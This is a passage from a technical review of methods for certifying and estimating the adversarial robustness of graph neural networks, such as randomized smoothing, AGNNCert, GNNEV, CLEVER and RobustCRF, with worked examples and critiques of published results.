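The true share of the votes is unknown, so a researcher estimates it from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit. Lai and colleagues use 10,000 copies and allow a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.9993, which caps the radius at 1.60 for s = 0.5. With 100 copies, the cap would be 0.75. Because of the allowed error, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. With about 560 test nodes, as in their Cora-ML experiment, a 0.1% chance of error per node means fewer than one false certificate on average.

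### Why these random draws cover the worst case

Expected vulnerability and smoothing both use random draws, but only smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee. Expected vulnerability describes an ordinary model, whose output an attacker can still change with a rare input. A smoothed model's prediction is the average over random draws, which changes slowly as the attacker changes the input.

The linear classifier from the earlier counterexample, with its margin of 0.2, shows this well. If we smooth it with Gaussian noise, the correct label's share is Φ(0.2/s), and the radius is

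R = s × Φ⁻¹(Φ(0.2/s)) = 0.2.

Attacks start to succeed at exactly this length, whatever the value of s. The formula is tight here because a flat boundary is the worst case it allows for.

The guarantee from this result is small compared with the random noise needed to support it. Abbahaddou and colleagues' main setting for Cora is close to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 in every entry. If 10,000 draws of this noise all left a node's label unchanged, the smoothed model would have a certified radius of about 0.85 for that node, measured over the whole feature table. The noise has a total length of about 520, so the certificate would cover only changes about 600 times shorter than the random ones.

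The smoothing guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not to the ordinary classifier inside it. Someone who certifies a smoothed GCN but deploys the plain GCN to save time has no guarantee. The time saved would be considerable, because Lai and colleagues needed nearly ten minutes to label the Cora-ML test nodes by smoothing.

### Adding and deleting edges at different rates

Gaussian noise doesn't suit edges, which are either present or absent. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann therefore published a version of randomized smoothing for sparse graphs in 2020. It deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing one with probability p₊. As with uniform draws, using a single rate for both would mostly add edges. The method also works for binary features.

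The guarantee is easiest to derive when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose the attacker deletes r edges. In a share p₋ʳ of the noisy copies of the clean graph, the noise has already deleted all r of them, and these copies look just like noisy copies of the attacked graph. The attack can only make a difference to the remaining copies. If the correct label has share p on the clean graph, its share on the attacked graph is therefore at least

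1 − (1 − p)/p₋ʳ.

The label keeps its majority if this is more than one half. The table gives the share of votes that this requires.

| Edges the attacker deletes | Share needed if noise deletes 40% of edges | Share needed if noise deletes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 99.9999995% | 99.4% |

With more noise, the same number of votes can certify a node against more deletions, as long as the classifier can still recognise the node. If 10,000 votes are unanimous, they can certify a node against up to 29 deletions at the 80% noise rate, but against fewer than ten at the 40% rate.

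Robustness to added edges depends on how well the noise hides them. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, a pair of nodes without an edge is linked in 20% of the noisy copies. If the attacker links the pair, the share rises to 40%. If p₊ were 0.4 instead, the pair would be linked in 40% of the copies either way. The noisy graphs would then contain no information about the original edges, so no edge attack could succeed, but the classifier couldn't learn anything from the edges either.

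Abbahaddou and colleagues used this method to compare GCORN with a plain GCN on Cora, certifying both against added and deleted features. They report that GCORN had higher certified accuracy for every number of additions and deletions they tested, but they show the values only in a plot. This result covers the worst case only for smoothed versions of the two models, so it doesn't show how the unsmoothed GCORN would perform under a strong attack. It also isn't fully independent evidence. A model that is more stable under random noise gets more consistent votes and therefore stronger certificates, so we would expect GCORN's lead from its good results under random noise.

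### How much accuracy does smoothing cost?

The noise that strengthens a certificate also damages the graph. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, a noisy copy of Cora-ML keeps about 3,200 of the original 7,981 edges and gains about 788,000 false ones, so only 0.4% of its edges are real. Lai and colleagues found that under these conditions a smoothed GCN had a clean accuracy of 14.0% and the same certified accuracy against 20 added edges. The worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures, so it is exactly 14.0%. With seven classes, a model would score roughly that if it gave every node the same label, so a narrow range doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs well.

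Lai and colleagues' own method, AuditVotes, tries to repair the damage in two ways. Before each vote, it rewires the noisy graph by removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between nodes with similar ones. The most successful version, SimAug, learns which features to compare. After each vote, a filter discards the vote if its confidence is low. Lai and colleagues prove that the guarantee, calculated from the remaining votes, still holds as long as the filter depends only on the noisy graph.

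The results below use a GCN. The certified figures are for 20 edge changes of the stated kind, and the AuditVotes columns show results with both SimAug and the filter.

| Graph and type of attack | Plain smoothing: clean | Plain smoothing: certified | AuditVotes: clean | AuditVotes: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, deletions | 70.0% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 65.9% |
| Cora-ML, deletions | 78.1% | 48.8% | 81.1% | 66.7% |
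| Citeseer, additions | 14.7% | 14.7% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Cora-ML, additions | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.2% | 71.3% |

The loss of clean accuracy is therefore mainly a problem for certificates against added edges, the kind of change attackers tend to prefer. Most of the recovery comes from SimAug's rewiring. On Cora-ML, 85% of edges join nodes of the same class in the original graph, compared with 17% in the noisy copies and 92% after rewiring.

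The last of these figures also suggests that the certified accuracy comes from relying much more on node features than on edges. SimAug uses node features to judge edges, and an attacker who may only change edges can't alter those features. This is a sensible defence if features are hard to fake, but the certificate gives no protection if they aren't. Lai and colleagues note that the rewiring helps less when the features are missing or uninformative.

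### Certificates that don't depend on chance

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) also uses voting, but without random noise. It splits the graph into T subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each edge to one subgraph. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes. A GNN labels the target node in each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

Adding or deleting one edge alters one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 22 of 30 subgraphs vote for label A and 6 vote for label B. Each changed vote can reduce A's lead by two, so an attacker needs to change at least eight edges to produce a tie at 14 votes each. The prediction is safe against seven edge changes, and against eight if ties go to A. This guarantee is deterministic, with no sampling error.

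In this first version of the method, an attacker who changes another node's features, or adds a fake node, can alter as many votes as that node has edges. A second version splits each edge into two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. A fake node, or another node whose features the attacker completely rewrites, can then affect only one vote, however many edges it has. This argument can't cover the target node's own features, because they appear in every subgraph. Abbahaddou and colleagues sample from a very different perturbation set, in which every node's features may change by a limited amount.

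Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy on node classification against 200 changed edges. With T subgraphs, the method can certify at most T/2 changes, because that many can overturn a unanimous vote. A guarantee against 200 edges therefore needs at least 400 subgraphs, more than either of the paper's defaults (30 for node classification and 300 for graph classification). Splitting the 8,416 edges that Li and Wang count in Cora-ML into 400 subgraphs would put about 21 in each. At most 42 of the 2,995 nodes would have an edge in a given subgraph, so nearly every vote would rest on the node's own features. As with heavy smoothing, a model with a guarantee this large hardly uses the graph.

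With fewer subgraphs, clean accuracy falls only modestly. The edge-based version lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73% to 70% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 81% on PubMed. Testing on Cora-ML took about 7 seconds, compared with 1,658 seconds for a smoothing method designed for fake nodes and 0.01 seconds for a plain GCN. Li and Wang also ran their method on Amazon2M, a network of products with 2.4 million nodes and 61.9 million edges. With 80 subgraphs, accuracy fell from 72% to 68% and testing took 107 seconds instead of 1.1. The certificates apply only to changes made at test time, and Li and Wang warn that they may be weaker if an attacker has poisoned the model during training.

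### Checking every possible change exactly

Both voting methods certify a modified classifier, whereas exact verification can determine whether an ordinary GNN is robust at a given node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a tool for this called GNNEV. It encodes the permitted changes and every layer of the network as mathematical constraints, then adds a constraint requiring some other label to score at least as high as the predicted one. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solution describes an altered graph on which the prediction fails.

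The number of constraints grows quickly, because a three-layer network uses information from every node within three steps of the target. GNNEV therefore starts with constraints for only the last layer and loose bounds on the outputs of earlier layers. If these are enough to rule out a different label, the proof is finished. Otherwise, GNNEV adds the preceding layer and tries again.

Liu and colleagues tested three-layer GNNs in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. They let the attacker delete up to 50 edges and gave the solver 300 seconds per node. These are the results for every node in two citation graphs:

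| Graph | Nodes | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,251 | 457 | 0 | 83.1% |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 2,980 | 315 | 17 | 90.0% to 90.5% |

On Cora, the lower and upper bounds meet. Checking the whole graph took about 8 seconds per node, or nearly six hours on one processor core.

A node whose predicted label is wrong can still count as robust if the label doesn't change, so these percentages aren't accuracies. They may also overstate robustness, because Liu and colleagues only checked whether the next class in the numbering could outscore the predicted class. They did this to match the tool they were comparing GNNEV with. CiteSeer has six classes, so four were left unchecked. In further experiments, they checked all the other classes.

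GNNEV's answer is exact only for a chosen list of node pairs that the attacker may change, which mainly limits its coverage of added edges. For deletions, the list can include every edge. For additions, Liu and colleagues included only one randomly chosen missing edge per node, out of the thousands that each node could gain. Even then, GNNEV failed to finish 152 nodes in CiteSeer when the budget was ten and each node took the maximum of its neighbours' values instead of the sum. An attacker who can link any two nodes has far more options, and an exact result for that case seems unlikely soon on graphs of this size.

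GNNEV can also find weaknesses in features. In a graph of Amazon users, changing only the username length, to a value from 1 to 10, could change the prediction for 29.1% of the tested nodes in a GNN that averages over neighbours. The tested nodes all had between 2 and 200 other nodes within three steps, so the result may not apply to the best-connected users.

### Estimating how far away the nearest attack is

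Research on image classifiers has produced robustness scores that need no attack and take less computation than exact verification. One of the best known, CLEVER, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates how far an input must move before its label changes. Let g(x) be the predicted class's lead over another class. If g never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the input must move at least g(x)/L to remove the lead.

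L is the largest gradient length anywhere near x, which is hard to calculate for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random points within a distance R of x and calculate the length of the gradient at each.
2. Keep only the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat for many batches, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest values.
4. Use the upper end of that distribution as L. The score is g(x)/L or R, whichever is smaller.

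The third step relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of a large sample behaves. The largest gradient in the sample is usually below the true maximum, and the fitted curve estimates how far below. For the linear classifier, the gradient has a length of 1 everywhere, so L is 1 and the score is 0.2, which is correct. CLEVER can find the distance to the boundary from the same random draws that practically never flipped the label, because it measures slopes and doesn't need the label to flip.

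The CLEVER score is still an estimate rather than a certificate, because a steep region that takes up a tiny part of the volume won't appear in the sample and the fitted curve can't predict it. Masked gradients are a more practical problem. Suppose a defence rounds every feature before passing it to the linear classifier. The output now moves in small jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would estimate L as zero and give the highest possible score, R, although a change of roughly 0.2 may still flip the label.

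Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answer this objection in *On Extensions of CLEVER* with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique that also helps attackers. The network still rounds its inputs when it makes a prediction, but the gradient calculation replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. In the example, this would bring the estimate of L back to 1 and the score to about 0.2. Weng and colleagues demonstrated the method on a 121-layer image network.

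This solves the problem for known transformations of the input, but the evaluator has to notice the masking and choose a suitable replacement. Mujkanovic and colleagues did the same when they replaced SVD-GCN's unstable step to attack it. An evaluator can therefore compute CLEVER without running an attack, but still needs some of the knowledge used to design a good one.

### Scores based on distances and confidence

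SPADE, which Cheng, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks at many data points together. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, once according to the inputs and once according to the model's outputs. It then looks for points that are close together in the first network and far apart in the second. If d_in and d_out are the distances between two points in these networks, the score reflects the largest ratio

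d_out / d_in.

A high ratio means the model turns a small difference in the input into a large one in the output. The measure captures the worst distortion among the available data, but it gives no guarantee about altered inputs between the data points, where an attacker would look.

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) evaluates a classifier on artificial images from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. If the classifier labels an image correctly, the image's score is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the wrong classes, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. Otherwise, the image scores zero. The classifier's score is the average over all the images. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.90 for the correct class and 0.05 for the most likely wrong class scores 0.85 × √(π/2), or about 1.07.

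Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the average L2 length of the smallest successful attack. A simple example contradicts the theorem as they state it. Suppose the input is a single number, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the correct label is A above 0.5 and B below. A classifier that applies this rule with complete confidence has a score of 1.25, but the smallest successful change is the distance to 0.5, which is 0.25 on average and never more than 0.5. An ordinary classifier can be confident about an input however close it is to the boundary. Such a bound would make more sense for a smoothed classifier, whose outputs can only change gradually.

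The score may still be useful for ranking models. Li and colleagues tested it on 17 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, and report that it ranked them much as a strong set of attacks did, with up to 2,000 times less computation on CIFAR-10. However, rescaling a model's logits changes the score without changing any label, a weakness the score shares with expected vulnerability. Li and colleagues offer a calibrated version that adjusts this scale using perturbations found by earlier attacks, so it is no longer attack-independent.

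### Could these scores work for single nodes?

Abbahaddou and colleagues considered CLEVER and SPADE as alternatives to expected vulnerability. They say that both could be extended to graph classification with a suitable definition of distortion, but that node classification is harder. They say they knew of no adaptation of either measure to graphs, and they present their own measure to fill this gap.

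SPADE is difficult to apply to node classification because it needs many separate inputs to compare. In graph classification each graph is one input, but node classification on Cora uses only one graph. A researcher could treat each node as an input, but a GNN's prediction for a node depends on its neighbourhood as well as its own features. The score would then depend on how the researcher defined the distance between two neighbourhoods, and there is no obvious best choice.

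CLEVER is much easier to adapt, at least for features. With the edges fixed, standard software can calculate the gradient, with respect to the feature table X, of the lead that a node's predicted class has over a rival class. Only the measure of the gradient's size has to change. If every row of X may change by a length of up to ε, the most harmful change moves each row directly against its own gradient, so the right measure is the sum of the lengths of the gradient's rows.

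In the earlier example of a node that averages four feature rows, the gradient with respect to each row is w/4, which has length 0.25, so the four lengths add up to 1. With a margin of 0.2, the score is 0.2/1 = 0.2. This is correct because moving all four rows by just over 0.2 in the worst direction flips the label.

The adapted score would take more computation, because every test node needs its own gradients. Adapting it to edge changes is harder, but a researcher could let each entry of the adjacency matrix vary between 0 and 1, as PGD does, and search there for the steepest gradient. The true maximum would also bound the effect of flipping whole edges, because the straight line from one graph to another runs through these fractional graphs. However, Cora has more than 3.6 million possible edges, so a sampled estimate of the maximum would be hard to trust.

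GREAT Score is the easiest of the three to compute for nodes because it only needs the model's outputs. We could average it over the test nodes instead of over generated images. But the score would then measure the model's confidence on the clean graph, and it would be the same whether a node's predicted label depended on one edge or fifty.

The gap in earlier work was also smaller than Abbahaddou and colleagues suggest. Sparse smoothing already gave attack-independent results for node classification in 2020, and it works with any architecture because it needs only the base model's predictions. Abbahaddou and colleagues used it themselves to compare GCORN with the GCN. Neither sparse smoothing nor expected vulnerability provides a guarantee for the original, unsmoothed model.

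## Where has expected robustness been used or adapted?

Sampled estimates of expected vulnerability seem to have been published only in the 2024 paper that introduced the measure and in Abbahaddou's thesis, which repeats them. Three other papers from the same research group use related ideas. One averages the change in output without a threshold, another returns to a worst-case definition, and the third uses the random sampler to build a defence. Researchers elsewhere have found ways to calculate similar probabilities without plain random sampling, mostly for models other than GNNs.

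### An average without a threshold

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, present NoisyGNN, which adds random noise to a GNN's hidden layers during training and prediction. It is a sibling of the expected robustness paper, which already cites it. Both papers consider all the altered graphs in the perturbation set, but NoisyGNN's "adversarial risk" is the average change in output:

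R_ε[f] = E[ d(f(G′), f(G)) ].

A model is robust at level γ if this average is at most γ, so there is no σ to choose. If the two measures use the same distance and the same random draws, R_ε[f] equals the area under the curve of expected vulnerability against σ, so a researcher who has saved the output distances can calculate both.

The average doesn't reflect how the changes are distributed. Suppose every draw changes one model's output by 0.02, while one draw in 25 changes a second model's output by 0.5 and the rest change nothing. Both models have a risk of 0.02, but at σ = 0.1 the first has an expected vulnerability of zero and the second has one of 4%.

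Ennadir and colleagues also claim that a low average guarantees worst-case robustness, the same mistake as in Lemma 3.2. The linear classifier with 1,433 features disproves this claim too.

Their upper bound does cover the worst case. They measure the output change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ. For a two-layer GCN whose edges change, the bound is

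γ = 2(‖W⁽¹⁾‖ ‖W⁽²⁾‖ ‖X‖ ε)² / β,

where β is the variance of the added noise. An edge attack can move the values that receive the noise by at most 2‖W⁽¹⁾‖‖W⁽²⁾‖‖X‖ε. The KL divergence between two Gaussian clouds with the same variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2β, which gives the bound. Later layers can't increase it.

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any output's probability to √(γ/2) when the KL divergence is γ. If γ is 0.02, a label that the noisy model returns in 80% of runs will still appear in at least 70% after any attack within the budget. More noise strengthens this guarantee, but Ennadir and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy.

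### Back to the worst case

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, study how a GNN's starting weights affect its robustness. They build on the NoisyGNN definition but change it to

R_ε[f] = E[ max over G′ in B_ε(G) of d(f(G′), f(G)) ].

The average is now only over clean graphs. On a single graph such as Cora, there is nothing to average, so the risk is the largest output change in the perturbation set. Ennadir and colleagues correctly note that a limit on the output change for the most harmful graph also holds for every other graph in the set. The earlier claim that a low average covers the worst case is incorrect.

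Their bound for feature changes resembles Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper, but replaces each layer's final weight norm with

2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W*‖,

where W₀ holds the starting weights, W* the weights towards which training converges, and t is the number of training steps. The powers of two come from assuming that each step can at most double the distance between the current weights and W*. After 300 steps, 2ᵗ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the bound says nothing useful about an actual model's robustness.

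Ennadir and colleagues note that a smaller learning rate allows a sharper factor, (1 + ηΛ)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and Λ is the most the gradient can change per unit of change in the weights. With η = 0.01 and Λ = 1, the factor is about 20 after 300 steps. After training, a researcher can measure the final weights directly and doesn't need a bound based on the starting ones, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to suspect that large starting weights and long training might reduce robustness.

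Their experiments support this suspicion. They trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and CiteSeer, then used Metattack and PGD to change 10% to 40% of the edges. As training continued, accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined, while clean accuracy levelled off. Models whose starting weights had a larger variance lost more accuracy under attack, with gaps of 5% to 15% between settings at some of the higher attack budgets.

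These results concern accuracy under attack, not expected vulnerability. But Ennadir and colleagues suggest tracking robustness during training, and random sampling could do this quickly. At the speed of the GCN training in the 2024 paper, 100 draws after each of 300 passes through Cora would take less than five minutes. It is an open question whether expected vulnerability would start to rise when accuracy under attack starts to fall.

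### Using the sampler as a defence

*Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) reuses the feature sampler most directly. Its defence, RobustCRF, adjusts a trained model's predictions without changing the model's weights. It uses a conditional random field, a statistical model that favours similar values for linked predictions, to link the output for a graph to the outputs for nearby altered graphs.

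There are far too many of these to include. Cora has a number of neighbours within 520 edge flips that takes more than 2,200 digits to write. RobustCRF therefore draws L of them at random and updates the output Y for the original input to

(wY + (1 − w) Σ gᵢYᵢ) / (w + (1 − w) Σ gᵢ).

Yᵢ is the output for the i-th neighbour, gᵢ measures how similar that neighbour is to the input, and w sets how much the original output counts. (The paper calls this weight σ, but it has nothing to do with the threshold in expected vulnerability.)

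Suppose an attack has lowered the probability of a node's correct label to 0.45 in a two-class problem, while five random neighbours give it an average probability of 0.60. If w is 0.5 and every gᵢ is 1, the new probability is

(0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 5 × 0.60) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.575,

and the correct label wins again. The original output has only a sixth of the total weight in this example, and its share shrinks as L grows unless w increases too.

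The update can run for several rounds, but each round also needs updated outputs for the neighbours, which have neighbours of their own. According to Abbahaddou and colleagues, K rounds with L neighbours take Lᴷ runs of the model, so three rounds with ten neighbours would take 1,000. They describe the method with one round, w = 0 and equal similarities as randomised smoothing with uniform noise.

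They tested RobustCRF with Gaussian noise and PGD on the node features. The table shows accuracy for a plain GCN and for RobustCRF:

| Dataset | Clean: GCN / RobustCRF | Noise, ψ = 0.5 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.7% / 80.6% | 77.9% / 78.3% | 76.4% / 76.4% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% / 70.3% | 66.7% / 68.2% | 67.6% / 67.9% |
| PubMed | 78.2% / 78.2% | 73.6% / 74.4% | 74.9% / 75.2% |
| CS | 89.2% / 88.2% | 88.9% / 88.3% | 86.9% / 85.6% |

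The improvement on these datasets is at most 1.6 points under noise and 0.3 points under PGD, though Abbahaddou and colleagues describe it as substantial. On CS, RobustCRF does slightly worse than the GCN. It gains about 9 to 11 points on Texas, a graph with only 183 nodes, but the GCN's clean accuracy there has a standard deviation of 18.5 points over ten runs, so that result is very uncertain.

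The linear classifier suggests why averaging over random neighbours does little against PGD. If an attack has lowered the score from 0.2 to −0.8, random noise around the attacked input raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so the average stays near −0.8 and the label stays wrong. Averaging can help only where the model is nonlinear enough for the average output to differ from the output at the attacked point.

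### A sampler for edges

RobustCRF also includes the edge sampler that the 2024 paper lacked. With a budget of r flips, it first draws the number of flips, d, with probability

C(r, d) / 2ʳ,

where C(r, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from r. It then flips d pairs of nodes at random.

Abbahaddou and colleagues present this as uniform sampling, but their formula tends to make fewer flips than a uniform draw would. There are C(N, d) graphs exactly d flips away, where N is the number of node pairs in the whole graph. With a budget of two flips on Cora, their formula leaves the graph unchanged in a quarter of draws, while a uniform draw has about a one in 1.8 million chance of making fewer than two flips. With a budget of 520, their formula makes 260 flips on average, while a uniform draw almost always makes 520.

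This helps in measuring robustness because it includes smaller changes. But almost all the flips are still additions, and anyone who uses the sampler should state which distribution the estimate is for.

The same formula also gives the similarity weights gᵢ for edge changes. When r is 10, a graph with five flips gets 252 times the weight of an unchanged copy, even though the unchanged copy is more similar to the original. The main experiments test edge changes only with DICE, which is close to random. RobustCRF scores 3.3 points higher than the GCN on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, and 0.6 points higher on Cora, but 0.3 points lower on CiteSeer.

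### A later test of GCORN

The RobustCRF experiments include GCORN, the defence for which the group had originally estimated expected vulnerability. Both studies describe the same noise level, the same 15% perturbation rate for PGD, two-layer models and ten repetitions. Their results are very different:

| Dataset and attack | GCORN study: GCN / GCORN | RobustCRF study: GCN / GCORN |
|---|---|---|
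| Cora, noise | 68.4% / 77.1% | 77.9% / 76.3% |
| Cora, PGD | 54.1% / 71.1% | 76.4% / 73.3% |
| CiteSeer, noise | 57.8% / 67.8% | 66.7% / 67.8% |
| CiteSeer, PGD | 52.3% / 65.6% | 67.6% / 69.1% |
| PubMed, noise | 68.3% / 73.1% | 73.6% / 72.4% |
| PubMed, PGD | 66.1% / 72.3% | 74.9% / 74.5% |
| CS, noise | 85.3% / 89.8% | 88.9% / 88.3% |
| CS, PGD | 71.3% / 79.6% | 86.9% / 87.1% |

GCORN beats the GCN in all eight comparisons in the first study but only three in the second. On Cora under PGD, GCORN leads by 17 points in the first study but trails by 3.1 points in the second, a deficit about four times the standard error of the difference.

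Most of the change comes from the GCN, which is much more accurate under attack in the later study. The original models ended in a small readout network, which the later study doesn't mention, and the two studies may have scaled the features differently.

In 2024, accuracy under attack and expected vulnerability gave matching rankings partly because GCORN led under noise and PGD. Abbahaddou and colleagues don't report expected vulnerability for the later models. If GCORN still had the lowest value on Cora, the two measures would now rank different models first. If the GCN did better on both, the rankings would still match, but the original ranking would depend on details of the setup. Running the estimator on the later models would show which is the case in a few minutes of computing time.

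### Have other researchers used the measure?

No well-known independent study samples expected vulnerability, although a full search of the papers that cite the 2024 work might find a lesser-known one. The clearest outside interest has been in GCORN rather than in the measure. Ngo and colleagues include GCORN in their benchmark but score it by the share of labels that their attacks flip.

Convenience may be part of the reason. The group itself runs its attacks with DeepRobust, a ready-made software package, so reporting accuracy under attack takes little extra work. To report expected vulnerability, a researcher has to adapt the code released with the 2024 paper and choose ε, σ and a feature scale, with no published values from other groups for comparison.

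Within the group, Abbahaddou, who defended his thesis in July 2025, gives expected robustness and RobustCRF a chapter each.

### Calculating the effect of noise directly

The effect of feature noise on a GNN's output can be estimated by random sampling, but it can also be calculated from how the noise spreads through the network. *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*, by Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, uses this second method for node classification. It treats each feature as uncertain because of noise or limited measurement precision, and tracks the moments of the feature's distribution, such as the mean and variance, from layer to layer.

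The calculation is exact when a layer only adds and multiplies. Suppose a node's score is the average of four feature rows, each multiplied by a weight vector of length 1, and every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in the four rows partly cancels, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.1/√4 = 0.05. If the noise is Gaussian and the node's margin is 0.2, the label flips when the score falls by at least four standard deviations. The probability of this is about one in 32,000, so a hundred random draws would almost certainly show no failures.

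Activation functions such as φ make this harder because they distort the distribution. A Taylor expansion approximates φ by a simple curve near the mean. If a value has mean μ and variance v before the function, then afterwards

mean ≈ φ(μ) + ½φ″(μ)v and variance ≈ φ′(μ)²v.

If the input to tanh has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the output has a mean of about 0.448, slightly below tanh(0.5) = 0.462, and a standard deviation of about 0.157. ReLU has a kink at zero, where an ordinary Taylor expansion doesn't work. Chernikova and colleagues also use a method based on pseudo-Taylor polynomials.

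They use the resulting distributions to derive probabilistic certificates against feature changes of limited L2 length. Unlike expected vulnerability, which involves no deliberate attacker, these certificates combine random uncertainty with a deliberate attack. In the four-row example, an attacker who lowers the score by 0.1 reduces the margin to two standard deviations, which raises the probability of a flipped label to 2.3%.

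Unlike separate images, neighbouring nodes in a graph have correlated noise, because they average some of the same feature rows. The next layer then combines this correlated noise. A GCN with 16 hidden values per node has 43,328 hidden values on Cora, so their full covariance matrix has about 1.9 billion entries. Many entries are zero because distant nodes share no feature rows, but the number of non-zero entries grows with each layer. Ignoring the correlations would save memory but could give the wrong variance.

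The result also comes node by node, whereas the graph-level event in expected vulnerability depends on the joint distribution of changes across nodes.

### Treating the model as linear near each input

*Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification* gives analytical estimators for ordinary classifiers. The basic idea is to replace the model near an input with a linear one. Let g be the predicted class's lead over a rival and ∇g its gradient with respect to the features. If every feature receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the probability that the rival overtakes the predicted class is approximately

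Φ(−g / (s‖∇g‖)).

For the node that averages four rows, the gradient has a total length of 0.5. With g = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this again gives Φ(−4), or about one in 32,000.

With several rival classes, the estimator has to account for how the predicted class's leads over them vary together. Suppose two rivals each have a 15.9% chance of overtaking the predicted class. If noise affects the two leads independently, the chance that at least one rival overtakes it is 29.2%. If the gradients of the leads point in the same direction, both rivals overtake it on the same draws, so the chance is 15.9%. The angle between the gradients determines where the chance falls between these two values.

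Using the linear method on Cora would take 6,000 gradients, one for each of the six rival classes at each of the 1,000 test nodes. Random sampling is already efficient here because one run of a GNN labels every node. The linear method would therefore save little time on common failures, but it could estimate probabilities far too small for sampling to detect.

The linear approximation's accuracy depends on the size of the noise. In the main setting of Abbahaddou and colleagues, the noise in a single node's features has a length of almost 10, and a GCN with ReLU may be far from linear over that distance. One could check the approximation by comparing linear estimates with sampled ones at a noise level where failures are common, but this would not show whether it holds for much rarer failures.

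### Estimating very rare failures

Webb and colleagues, whose 2019 measure counts flipped labels instead of changes in confidence, use a technique called multilevel splitting. It breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. A simple version works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and calculate how close each comes to flipping the label, for example from the lead of the best rival class.
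2. Keep the 100 that come closest. The score of the weakest of these becomes the first level.
3. Copy them until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that leaves the perturbation set or falls below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, raising the level each time, until at least a tenth of the samples flip the label.

The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares of samples that pass each stage. If a tenth pass each of 14 stages, the estimate is 0.1¹⁴, or 10⁻¹⁴.

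That is roughly the probability for the linear classifier with a margin of 0.2. A tenth of random draws lower its score by at least 0.034, and a tenth of those lower it by at least 0.061, so the samples move steadily towards the boundary. If 20 small changes per copy are enough at each stage, the procedure takes about 261,000 runs of the model. At the speed used earlier for Cora, this would take around 40 minutes, compared with 30,000 years for plain sampling. Even under ideal conditions, the standard error would be about 35% of the estimate, but that is enough to distinguish 10⁻¹⁴ from 10⁻¹³.

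The method needs little adaptation for feature changes on a graph. With a two-layer GCN, the random changes can be limited to the features of nodes within two steps of the node being classified. To estimate the graph-level expected vulnerability, the researcher can use the output distance as the score and raise the level until it reaches σ. The same run also gives the vulnerability at each lower threshold used.

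Edges are harder to handle. A small random change might replace one flipped pair of nodes with another, but most pairs don't affect the chosen node, and the ones that do can change its score abruptly. Many samples may then have the same score, so the method can't be used to rank them by how close they are to failure. Sampling pairs near the node more often would help, as long as the calculation corrects for it.

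Splitting can also miss a harmful region surrounded by harmless perturbations with low scores, because it discards samples that would have to pass through them to reach the region. A low estimate is therefore not a certificate. If the procedure reaches the last level, however, the samples that flip the label are successful attacks.
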